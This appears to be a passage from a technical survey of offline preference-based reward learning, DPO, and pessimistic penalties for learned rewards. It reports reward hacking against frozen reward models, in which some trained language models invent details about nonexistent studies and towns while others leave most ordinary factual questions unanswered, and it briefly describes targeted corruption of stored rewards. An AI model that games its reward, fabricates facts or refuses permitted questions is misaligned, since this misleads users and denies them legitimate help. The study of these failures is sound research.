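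Using a smaller discount factor for uncertain actions is pessimistic only when values are positive. With a next value of −50, the smaller discount factor raises the estimate from −49.5 to −35 and makes the uncertain action look better. Yang, Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming rewards between 0 and 1. But comparisons of equal-length segments don't determine the zero point of a learned reward, so anyone who applies the method to learned rewards has to shift them above zero first.

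An ablation on seven Meta-World tasks, with ten comparisons per task, separates the effects of the two changes. Preference Transformer, a widely used reward model, averaged 45.8 across the tasks, and the variable discount with random pairs averaged 58.1. Adding disagreement between reward networks didn't help (56.8), but selecting pairs by value raised the average to 83.5. Peg insertion and sweep accounted for about two thirds of this gain over random pairs.

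Yang, Hu and colleagues also trained the same offline algorithm on zero, random and negated rewards. The comparison with the results from learned rewards is uncomfortable. OPRL is Shin and colleagues' method with ensemble disagreement.

| Task | Zero | Random | Negated | OPRL | Preference Transformer | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 16.7 | 59.1 |
| Push-wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 74.8 | 102.2 |
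| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 78.5 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 45.4 |

On the push, push-wall and sweep tasks, both older methods produced worse policies with ten preference comparisons than a reward of zero did. The offline algorithm was IQL, which learns by weighted imitation and copies the data when the reward is zero. A bad reward model shifts the weights towards the wrong actions, so a reward learned from a few comparisons can produce a worse policy than no reward.

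OPRIDE's scores on push and soccer are weak evidence that its learned reward helped. It beat the zero reward by less than two points on push and did about as well as the negated reward on soccer. The result on sweep is more convincing, because OPRIDE's reward more than doubled the score there. Copying the sweep data gave a poor policy, since only 5% of the data came from a scripted controller with added noise.

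### Getting more from each answer

When people judge independent pairs, most segments appear only once, and each answer shows which of two segments is better but not by how much. Choi and colleagues' method, Listwise Reward Estimation (LiRE), builds ranked lists instead. A person compares a new segment with the middle one in the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on until its place is clear. Segments judged equal share a rank.

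With 100 answers per list, 500 answers rank about 237 segments, whereas 500 independent pairs would cover 1,000. But the lists imply roughly 5,700 comparisons, or 11 per answer, and the reward model trains on all of them.

LiRE also replaces the exponentials in the Bradley–Terry formula with the rewards themselves, which must then be positive:

P(A preferred to B) = R̂(A) / [ R̂(A) + R̂(B) ].

If the odds are 3 to 1 that segment A is preferred to B, and 3 to 1 that B is preferred to C, the usual formula gives C, B and A evenly spaced rewards of 0, 1.1 and 2.2. The linear formula gives them 1, 3 and 9, so the gap between the best two segments is three times the gap between the worst two. Offline training on the linear rewards therefore favours the best behaviour over merely good behaviour more strongly.

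Choi and colleagues tested the two changes separately. These are success rates after 500 simulated answers:

| Reward model | Box-close | Lever-pull |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs, exponential formula | 10.3% | 50.5% |
| Ranked lists, exponential formula | 22.7% | 57.9% |
| Independent pairs, linear formula | 11.3% | 70.2% |
| Ranked lists, linear formula | 51.5% | 95.7% |
| True reward | 93.4% | 98.5% |

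Across eight Meta-World tasks, policies trained on the true reward succeeded 86% of the time. Policies trained with the standard reward model succeeded 40% of the time with 500 answers and 44% with 1,000, while those trained with LiRE reached 75% and 83%. OPRL's ensemble averaged 43% with either number of answers, so an ensemble helped little on these tasks. The standard model never reached 50% on three tasks where Choi and colleagues used up to 2,000 answers, so a shortage of answers was apparently not its main problem.

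These results show more than most about the effect of the reward, because the data and the offline algorithm stayed the same. On one button-pressing task with a wall in the way, the policy trained with the standard reward model succeeded 0.1% of the time, while the policy trained with LiRE succeeded 79.1% of the time. The methods differed much less on the drawer task, where every method based on a reward model succeeded at least 88% of the time.

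On the same button task, training on the true reward led to a success rate of only 56.3%. A reward that defines success isn't always the best one to train on, and a learned reward that exaggerates differences among good segments may guide the algorithm better.

LiRE depends on the labeller distinguishing between segments with similar returns. The simulated labeller called two segments equal if their returns differed by less than 12.5. When Choi and colleagues doubled this threshold on a button task, the ranked lists lost their advantage over independent pairs. LiRE also fell well short of the true reward on harder control problems. On a walking humanoid, LiRE's return was 104, compared with 251 for the true reward and 84 for independent pairs with the linear formula.

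### Wrong answers

If a fraction q of answers is flipped at random, a segment that should win with probability P wins with probability q + (1 − 2q)P. For q = 0.4, a segment that should always win does so only 60% of the time. The segments keep their order as long as q is below one half, so with unlimited answers random flips would mostly shrink the learned differences. Flips do more harm when there are few answers, because each answer carries less information. When both answers to a question are equally likely, a perfectly reliable answer gives 1 bit, but one with a 40% chance of being flipped gives only about 0.03 bits, so 500 such answers give roughly 15 bits.

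Bradley–Terry training is also sensitive to mislabeled preferences. It adjusts the reward in proportion to 1 minus the predicted probability of the recorded label. If the model correctly gives a segment a 95% chance of being preferred, a correct label has a weight of 0.05 and a flipped label has a weight of 0.95, 19 times as much.

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, propose SARA, which discards the pairings between preferred and rejected segments and collects all preferred segments in one set and all rejected segments in another. A network turns randomly chosen halves of each set into vectors, and training makes vectors from the same set more similar and vectors from different sets less similar. The trained network then computes one vector for the whole preferred set. The reward at each step is the cosine similarity between that vector and the vector of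 the trajectory so far. A mislabelled segment has little influence on the result because it is one member of a large set.

Rajaram and colleagues used existing preference data for six D4RL datasets, with 100 to 500 pairs each, and flipped up to 40% of the answers that weren't ties. They compared SARA with Preference Transformer, with a version of it that drops the answers it fits worst, and with DPPO, which trains a policy from predicted preferences without a reward model. Averaging their normalized scores over the six datasets gives:

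| Answers flipped | Preference Transformer | Same, dropping suspect answers | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 70.7 |

IQL with the true reward averaged 76.2. SARA's average hardly changed until 40% of the answers were flipped, whereas Preference Transformer lost about ten points at 20%. Dropping suspect answers recovered part of this loss. To check whether SARA's stability came from its use of sets, Rajaram and colleagues also trained a version that compared individual segments and then fitted a Bradley–Terry reward. On Hopper-medium-replay with 10% of the answers flipped, this version scored 65.2, compared with 83.7 for the original SARA.

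These results call for caution because four of the six datasets, the two Hopper and the two Kitchen ones, fell below Shin and colleagues' threshold for sensitivity to the reward. That screening used AWR rather than IQL, and Rajaram and colleagues report no zero-reward runs to show whether IQL is also insensitive on these datasets. On Walker2d-medium-expert, every method scored about 109 with up to 20% of labels flipped, so this dataset can't show which method is better. On Kitchen-partial, Preference Transformer with 40% of labels flipped scored 50.9, higher than the 44.9 scored with the true reward.

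The scores are also noisy. On Hopper-medium-replay, Preference Transformer scored 74.5, 86.3, 49.8 and 58.7 as the flip rate rose, although more mistakes are very unlikely to have helped. On Hopper-medium-expert, DPPO's score fell from 108.1 to 28.9 at a 20% flip rate, then rose to 55.1 at 40%. Rajaram and colleagues report that SARA's advantage over each method is statistically significant across 24 combinations of dataset and flip rate. But the four flip rates on each dataset share the same recordings and most of the same answers, so the 24 results aren't independent and the test overstates the certainty.

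LiRE also tolerated randomly flipped answers. On lever-pull, it did better with 30% of answers flipped than training on independent pairs with the linear formula did with none flipped. However, all these experiments flip answers independently, so they don't test errors that labellers share. If most labellers prefer a hopper that leans, the preferred segments will have leaning in common, and SARA will reward it.

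### Corrupted reward entries

Errors can also enter after the reward model has done its work, for instance if a sensor fault or an attacker changes the stored rewards. Random and deliberate changes have very different effects. If each entry has a probability p of being replaced by a random number with mean m, its expected value becomes

(1 − p) r + p m.

This is the true reward scaled down and shifted by a constant, which preserves the ranking of policies when episodes don't end early. If each entry instead changes sign with probability p, its expected value is (1 − 2p) r, which preserves the ranking as long as p is below one half.

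The mean of the recorded rewards only gets close to these averages if there are enough records. Suppose two actions have true rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and random numbers between 0 and 1 replace 30% of the entries. The expected gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.07. With 1,000 records of each action, the worse action will almost never have the higher mean by chance, but with ten records of each it will about one time in six.

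An attacker who chooses which records to change needs to change far fewer of them. Setting the reward to zero in 167 of the better action's 1,000 records lowers that action's average reward below 0.5. Those 167 are about 8% of all 2,000 records, whereas changing 30% at random did no harm. Ma and colleagues' attacks on recorded rewards worked in the same way.

Yang, Hu and colleagues tested policies trained with every reward either replaced by a random number or negated. Over seven Meta-World tasks, policies trained on OPRIDE's learned reward scored 60.2 on average. The average was 36.2 with random rewards, almost the same as the 36.7 with zeros, and 17.8 with negated rewards, so reversing the reward did more harm than removing it completely.

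The effect of corrupted data also depends on the offline algorithm. Rui Yang, Han Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, corrupted states, actions, rewards and next states in offline datasets and found that IQL was notably more resilient than the other algorithms they tested. They attribute this to IQL's policy step, which imitates recorded actions instead of searching for the action with the highest estimated value. Corrupted next states still harmed IQL by producing extreme value targets. Their modified version, Robust IQL, limits the influence of these targets.

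### Rewards that fail for a new policy

A learned reward can work for the policy trained alongside it but mislead a new one, as the adversarially learned reward in Gleave and colleagues' maze did. In *On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) found such relearning failures with rewards learned from preferences, both in small tabular environments and in simulated robot control. The severity of the failures depended on the reward model's design and the trajectories it was trained on.

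The usual cause of this failure occurs only in online training, where the improving policy generates the trajectories that people compare. Late in training, these trajectories show mostly competent behaviour, so the reward model may become less accurate on the clumsy behaviour that a new policy starts with. The original policy is unaffected because it no longer behaves that way.

Offline training has no such companion policy, and every policy is new to the reward model. The algorithm uses r̂ only on recorded transitions, so a poor early policy can't reach a state that r̂ overrates and collect the reward. The finding about trajectories still applies. A developer who learns a reward on one dataset and uses it to label another is also relying on it to guide a new policy through unfamiliar behaviour, so a good result on the first dataset doesn't guarantee one on the second.

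### Learning the environment before the task

Learning as much as possible from the unlabelled recordings can also reduce the number of answers needed. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a representation of where actions lead. Let M(s, a; s′, a′) be the expected discounted number of future visits to the pair (s′, a′) after taking action a in state s. The value of taking a in s is the sum of M times the reward over all pairs (s′, a′), so M contains everything about the environment that the value depends on, without any information about the task.

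The method approximates M by the dot product of two learned vectors, F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′). The vector z specifies a task and is the dataset average of B(s, a) r(s, a). The policy for that task chooses the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. Training on unlabelled data therefore produces policies for many tasks at once, and people's answers are needed only to estimate z, which has at most a few hundred components.

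To find z, write b_A for the average of B over the steps of segment A. The method sets

P(A preferred to B) = exp(z · b_A) / [ exp(z · b_A) + exp(z · b_B) ]

and chooses the z that best fits the answers. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward that is linear in B. The method has no separate reward network, but it still uses a reward, restricted to a form that a few answers can pin down. A second stage then adjusts F and B together with z.

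The tests used recordings made by an exploration program that had no task, with 2,000 simulated answers for each task. Episodes all last 1,000 steps, so there is no length bias. These are average returns over four tasks in each domain, computed from the published task scores:

| Domain | OPRL | LiRE | Search for z only | With adjustment of F and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 276 | 313 | 424 | 622 |
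| Walker | 254 | 232 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 379 | 663 | 847 |
| PointMass | 337 | 102 | 69 | 571 |

LiRE did very well on its own benchmark but came behind OPRL in three of the four domains. OPRL could choose its comparisons in this experiment, which may explain part of the difference. On the Quadruped tasks, cutting the number of answers from 2,000 to 200 reduced the new method's return by only about 10%, and the method still did better than the others with 20% of the answers flipped.

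Yang, Hsu and colleagues added an explicit reward network to their own method to measure how much it would reduce performance. The average return fell from 622 to 537 on Cheetah and from 847 to 714 on Quadruped. The network's predicted rewards had clustered towards the middle of the range, so excellent and mediocre states received similar rewards.

In PointMass, a point robot starts in the top-left of four rooms and has to reach the middle of one of them. The full method earned 927 when the goal was in the starting room but only 6 when it was in the bottom-right room, which the recordings rarely show. Yang, Hsu and colleagues attribute this gap to the uneven coverage and the weak information in the answers. The best of the comparison methods that received true rewards for 10,000 transitions earned only 236 in the bottom-right room, which supports the first explanation and suggests that more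 accurate answers alone would not have solved the problem.

Their theoretical bound contains both kinds of coverage. With n answers and a vector z of d components, the loss in value is at most of the order of

√( d log(1/δ)/n + λ ) / (λ_min + λ) + ε_FB,

where δ is the probability that the bound fails and λ is a small regularization constant. The term ε_FB is the error of the representation learned from unlabelled data. The number λ_min measures how much the compared segments differ in the direction of B that the comparisons test least. If all compared segments look alike in some respect, λ_min is close to zero and the bound is very loose, however many answers there are. The method applies no pessimism to the reward, so the comparisons have to cover every direction and not only those that matter for the best policy.

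### Whether more accurate rewards gave better policies

Rajaram and colleagues measured the correlation between learned and true rewards over all recorded transitions. SARA's reward had a higher correlation than the rewards from both versions of Preference Transformer in all 24 combinations of dataset and flip rate. SARA's policy had the highest return of the three in 15 of them, more than the eight expected by chance, so the most accurate reward often but not always went with the best policy.

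Of the two versions of Preference Transformer, the more accurate one (the one with the higher correlation) had the higher return in 13 of 24 cases, about as often as expected by chance. On Kitchen-partial, the more accurate version had the lower return at every flip rate.

Some policies scored well even though their learned reward had a slightly negative correlation with the true reward. On Hopper-medium-expert with no labels flipped, Preference Transformer's reward had a correlation of −0.09, yet its policy scored 89.6. SARA's reward had a correlation of 0.55, and its policy scored 80.5, about the same as a policy trained on the true reward (80.8). On Walker2d-medium-expert with 40% of labels flipped, a policy trained on a reward with a correlation of −0.14 scored 93.7.

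Part of this is explained by datasets on which the learned policy depends little on the reward. The correlation is also a poor measure of reward error, because errors on rare transitions barely change it and, unlike EPIC, it doesn't remove the effects of reward shaping.

Reward accuracy and policy success moved together more clearly on datasets where learning required a good reward. On box-close, Choi and colleagues plotted learned against true rewards for individual segments. Using ranked lists brought the learned rewards closer to the true ones, and the success rate also rose. Adding the linear formula mainly widened the gaps between the best segments and the rest. Together, the two changes raised the success rate from 10% to 52%. An average over all transitions gives no special weight to the few best segments, although the policy's success depends on ranking them correctly.

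## Language models trained on fixed preference data

Developers tune language models on similar data, except that people compare two answers to a prompt instead of two segments of robot movement. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the prompt as the state and the whole answer as the action, so an episode has only one step. Training starts from a reference model, usually one already trained to imitate good answers.

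Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model only on the recorded comparisons. The other common method fits a reward model to the comparisons, freezes it, and then runs reinforcement learning. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This method is offline only in the sense that it collects no new human labels.

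The robot algorithms used the learned reward r̂ only on recorded transitions. In language model training, a frozen reward model also scores answers unlike any that people compared, and training reinforces the answers it scores too highly.

### The objective and the implicit reward

Both methods have the same objective for a prompt x and an answer y:

maximize E[ r̂(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over answers from π. This is the one-step case of the behaviour regularization described earlier, and the best policy has the same form:

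π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

DPO uses this equation in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

r̂(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

Every policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, called its implicit reward. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the term β log Z(x) cancels because both answers have the same prompt. DPO can then adjust the policy directly to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It needs no separate reward network, but errors in the implicit reward still affect the policy.

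When β is small, fitting the recorded preferences requires large changes in probability. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one creates a reward difference of only 0.14, which predicts the recorded choice with a probability of 53%. Raising that to 90% requires the ratio of the two answers' probabilities to change by a factor of about 3.5 billion. If the rejected answer's probability stays the same, a 200-token preferred answer can produce this change when each of its tokens becomes about 12% more likely.

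### What DPO learns from a dataset

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the policy that minimizes the DPO loss on a given dataset. Let π_w(y|x) be the share of answer y among the preferred answers to x, and π_l(y|x) its share among the rejected ones. If the preferred and rejected answers are independent draws, the policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × [ π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x) ]^(1/β).

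If preference labels are random, each answer is as common among the preferred answers as among the rejected ones, and direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves the policy at the reference model. If the rejected answers come from the reference model and β, the strength of the penalty for departing from that model, is 1, DPO imitates the preferred answers by reproducing their distribution. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, better preferred answers consistently improved the trained model, while the quality of the rejected answers had little effect.

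With a smaller β, a rare answer can gain a lot of weight from a few comparisons. Suppose β = 0.1 and a common answer wins 6,000 of its 10,000 comparisons. Its ratio of wins to losses is 1.5, so its weight grows by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A rare answer that wins three of its four comparisons has a ratio of 3, so its weight grows by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The formula doesn't account for four comparisons being much weaker evidence than 10,000.

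Wrong labels distort the same ratio. An answer that should win 90% of its comparisons has a ratio of 9, but if 30% of the labels are flipped, it wins only 66% and the ratio drops to 1.9. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that every method tested got worse when up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset were flipped, and that plain DPO was highly sensitive to the flips. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports that, in similar tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-1.5B, a method that estimates which labels are wrong did best at every flip rate from 5% to 30%.

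### Why a KL penalty is weak pessimism

A pessimistic algorithm should discount the estimated rewards of answers that are rare in the data. The KL penalty discourages rare answers, but it grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. Raising an answer's probability from q to p adds roughly βp log(p/q) to the penalty. With β = 0.05, raising a one-in-a-million answer to 1% increases the objective if r̂ scores it more than about 0.46 above the alternatives. For a one-in-a-billion answer, the required advantage is only about 0.81, although the comparisons provide far less evidence about its quality.

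Whether a KL penalty is enough to prevent reward errors from misleading the policy depends on how large the rare errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can work well if the error is light-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls very quickly as its size grows. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high learned reward but are no better than the reference model. The reward models they measured appeared to be light-tailed, so this failure may be uncommon in practice.

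A chi-squared penalty is much stricter than the KL term. It replaces that term with the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over answers sampled from π. Raising an answer's probability from q to p adds a penalty of about βp²/q, and the one-in-a-million answer would need an advantage of about 500 to reach a probability of 1%.

The earlier three-action example shows the difference. The learned reward overrated action C, which made up 0.1% of the data and had a true reward of 0. If the data's action frequencies serve as the reference policy, the best regularized policies are:

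| β | Share of C, KL | Regret, KL | Share of C, chi-squared | Regret, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 0.027 | 0.2% | 0.030 |
| 0.03 | 56% | 0.450 | 0.5% | 0.004 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.800 | 10% | 0.081 |

With the KL penalty, no value of β brings the regret much below 0.027. A large β makes the policy choose B too often, and a small β makes it choose C. The chi-squared penalty keeps the probability of C low even when β is small enough for the policy to favour A over B, but it also fails if β is close to zero.

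### The chi-squared guarantee

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that training with a chi-squared penalty requires good coverage of only one good policy. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of r̂ on answers from the reference model, and let C(π) be the average of π/π_ref over answers from π. The coverage coefficient used earlier is the maximum of this ratio instead of its average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the return of any policy π under r̂ differs from its true return by at most ε√C(π).

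Suppose π̂ maximizes Ĵ(π) − βC(π). The three brackets of the regret bound then give

regret ≤ ε√C(π*) + β[ C(π*) − C(π̂) ] + ε√C(π̂).

The trained policy appears in two terms, ε√C(π̂) − βC(π̂). Their sum is at most ε²/(4β), however badly the data covers π̂. Therefore

regret ≤ ε√C(π*) + βC(π*) + ε²/(4β).

A KL penalty doesn't allow this cancellation, because C(π̂) can grow far faster than the divergence.

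Huang and colleagues turn the idea into an algorithm, χPO, by changing one line of DPO. χPO replaces DPO's log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). The guarantee requires a policy class that can represent the best regularized policy, and its constants grow exponentially with the range of the true reward. The ideal β depends on how well the data cover the unknown best policy, and Huang and colleagues don't know how to choose β from data. The penalty also can't correct errors that labellers share.

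Their theoretical example also shows how DPO can favor answers that are absent from the data. Under the reference model, one answer, a₀, has probability 1/2, and two others, a₁ and a₂, each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. The reward class contains only two functions. Both give a₀ a reward of 0.5, but one gives 1 to a₁ and the other gives 1 to a₂, and all other rewards are 0. There is about a 13.5% chance that neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in any comparison. In that case, the data can't distinguish the two functions, so training may choose the wrong one.

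If the learned reward function wrongly favours a₂, then with n = 1,000 and β = 0.07, DPO gives a₂ a probability of about 56%, even though nobody judged that answer. The probability of every recorded answer falls, including the preferred ones. A chi-squared penalty with the same β would limit a₂'s probability to about 0.3%. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO gives no signal to increase the probability of a good answer missing from the data. Their result treats each answer separately, but the two reward functions in this example link the rewards of different answers, as the shared parameters of a neural network also do.

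To test χPO, Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion parameters, to summarize text. GPT-4o judged how often the summaries beat a baseline. These are averages of three training runs, where an epoch is one pass through the data:

| β | Epochs | Win rate, χPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
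| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise at the usual DPO setting (first row). χPO does better when training runs longer or the penalty is weak. Since the chi-squared penalty is stronger at the same β, the table mainly shows that χPO is less sensitive to poorly chosen settings. χPO also lost some quality after four epochs at β = 0.05.

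### Rewards that are good only on ordinary behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume only that the learned and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the reference model. They do not bound the reward error. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a reward and getting a lower true return than the base policy.

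Their bound measures each reward in standard deviations under the base policy. Let G be the policy's gain in true reward over the base policy and Ĝ its gain in learned reward. Let D be the chi-squared divergence, which equals C(π) − 1 if the base policy is the reference. Then

G ≥ [ Ĝ − √((1 − ρ²) D) ] / ρ.

The derivation of this bound writes the standardized learned reward as ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error uncorrelated with the true reward. The error has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its mean under the new policy is at most √D. Rearranging gives the bound.

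In the three-action example, ρ is about 0.82. Always choosing A has a divergence of 0.67, and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.41 standard deviations (the actual gain is 0.75). Always choosing C has a divergence of 999, and the bound allows a loss of up to 16 standard deviations (the actual loss is 14). A correlation measured on ordinary behaviour is therefore useful only for policies that stay close to that behaviour.

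Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments, training policies with new interaction and a fixed, faulty reward. In the language-model task, a larger reward model served as the true reward. In the glucose task, a simulated pump gives insulin to a diabetic patient, and the faulty reward puts too much weight on saving money on insulin. The scores are median true rewards over five runs, in thousands for glucose and traffic:

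| Penalty | Language model | Glucose | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.16 | −599.0 | −57.38 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 | −1.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 | −1.29 |
| Chi-squared on visited states and actions | – | −47.6 | −1.15 |
| Base policy, no training | 16.37 | −72.6 | −2.28 |

For the language model, using either penalty mattered far more than which one was used. Chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, but the standard deviation across the KL runs was 0.27. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength for each method using the true reward, which a developer couldn't do without better labels. They also found that enough training could exploit the larger reward model that served as the true reward, so it is an imperfect measure of quality.

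On the glucose task, penalizing changes in the actions failed to improve on the base policy. Slightly smaller doses look harmless at each step, but they add up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing changes in the visited states as well as the actions prevented this. The two penalties are equivalent for language models that give single answers, but they differ for models that act over many turns. In that setting, a KL penalty on each action might miss small changes that add up to harm.

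### True quality under a frozen reward model

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) summarizes a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. Optimizing against a smaller reward model raised the gold score at first but eventually lowered it.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found a plateau instead. They trained policies based on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B for 600 steps with β = 0.005. The learned reward came from frozen reward models built on the same two base models, and the gold score came from two larger reward models built on 8-billion-parameter models. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in learned reward was not matched by a gain in the gold score. In one run, the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the learned reward kept rising.

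The gold score never fell by more than 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty. In single runs, the fall was 0.067 with β = 0.001 and at most 0.007 with β = 0.01 or 0.05. Longer training or a weaker penalty might still reproduce the decline that Gao and colleagues saw.

Policies trained with the Qwen and Llama reward models learned very different behavior, even though both reward models learned from the same pool of data and were equally accurate (79.8%) on held-out comparisons. When asked about studies, towns and companies that don't exist, policies trained with the Qwen reward model invented details 97% to 100% of the time. Those trained with the Llama reward model did so 17% and 30% of the time, but left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Before this training, the two policy models invented details in 83% and 95%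 of cases and left 10% and 21% of ordinary questions unanswered. The reward models' average accuracy on comparisons did not reveal either problem.

In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same set-up to test better reward models. Partway through training, they replaced a Qwen reward model trained on 3,000 comparisons with one trained on 20,000 or 80,000, or with a Llama reward model trained on 20,000. Within 30 steps, the gold score was higher than with the original reward model in all nine tests (three replacements for each of three policies). The model trained on 80,000 comparisons reduced the gap between learned and gold scores the most, and the ranking of the three replacements was the same at step 200.

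Results were less stable when Wang, Zhang and colleagues edited the reward model artificially. They changed how much it favoured headings, lists and summaries, then ranked six edited versions by their effect on the same gap. The ranking at step 200 was largely the reverse of the ranking at about step 25, with a rank correlation of −0.77. Comparing reward models after a short training run can therefore identify the wrong one as better.

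They also found that the closed-form solution overstates the effect of β. After an edit that favoured headings and lists, raising β from 0.0025 to 0.01 should have cut the eventual change in formatting to a quarter. The change only roughly halved, and its initial speed was about the same. In a short training run, the number of steps may limit the policy's drift more than the KL penalty does.

*CroCo* (2026) reports a small experiment comparing DPO on a fixed set of answers with DPO on newly generated answers, both labelled by the same reward model. DPO on the fixed set rose to about 0.6 above the baseline and stayed there, while DPO on new answers stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. The paper's explanation is that repeatedly scoring new answers amplifies the reward model's biases.

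New answers can help greatly if their labels are accurate. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that each round of on-policy training can improve coverage for the next, so it needs fewer comparisons than any method that samples only from the original model. Labels from a frozen reward model don't provide this benefit where the reward model is wrong.

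### Which results from control tasks apply

The theory of coverage and pessimism applies to language models because answering a prompt is a one-step case of the same problem. The survival instinct is harder to transfer because Li and colleagues' proof relies on the dataset containing no rewards for actions missing from it. A frozen reward model supplies such rewards. DPO can favour an answer that was never compared with another because its KL penalty is only weakly pessimistic.

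An uninformative reward should also give a different result. With a reward of zero, the best policy under a KL penalty is exactly the reference model, so training adds nothing, though the policy may still be good if the reference model is. On Hopper-medium, by contrast, ATAC with a zero reward did far better than behaviour cloning.

That improvement came largely from length bias, which has no obvious counterpart when the data consists of single answers. A hopper's recording stops when it falls, but a language model ends its own answer, and a short answer isn't a sign of failure. In Wang, Du and colleagues' data, the shorter answer won 55.6% of the comparisons. Language model researchers use "length bias" to mean a different problem, a reward model overrating long answers. In one combination of policy and reward model, answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens, and length was associated with about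 30% of the increase in the gap between learned and gold scores.

A dataset in which both answers to every prompt are good might provide another kind of positive data bias. Pan and colleagues' results on preferred answers suggest this but don't test it, because the labels still identified the better answer. A direct test would be to train on such data with random and fully reversed labels. The tests with flipped labels flipped at most 30% of them, so most labels were still correct.

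Length bias could return when language models act over many steps, such as when they use a computer. If developers stop recording when the model gets stuck or breaks something, longer recordings may also be better. If they stop recording when the model succeeds, shorter recordings could be better, as in the goal-reaching tasks. The experiments with single answers provide no evidence about either case.
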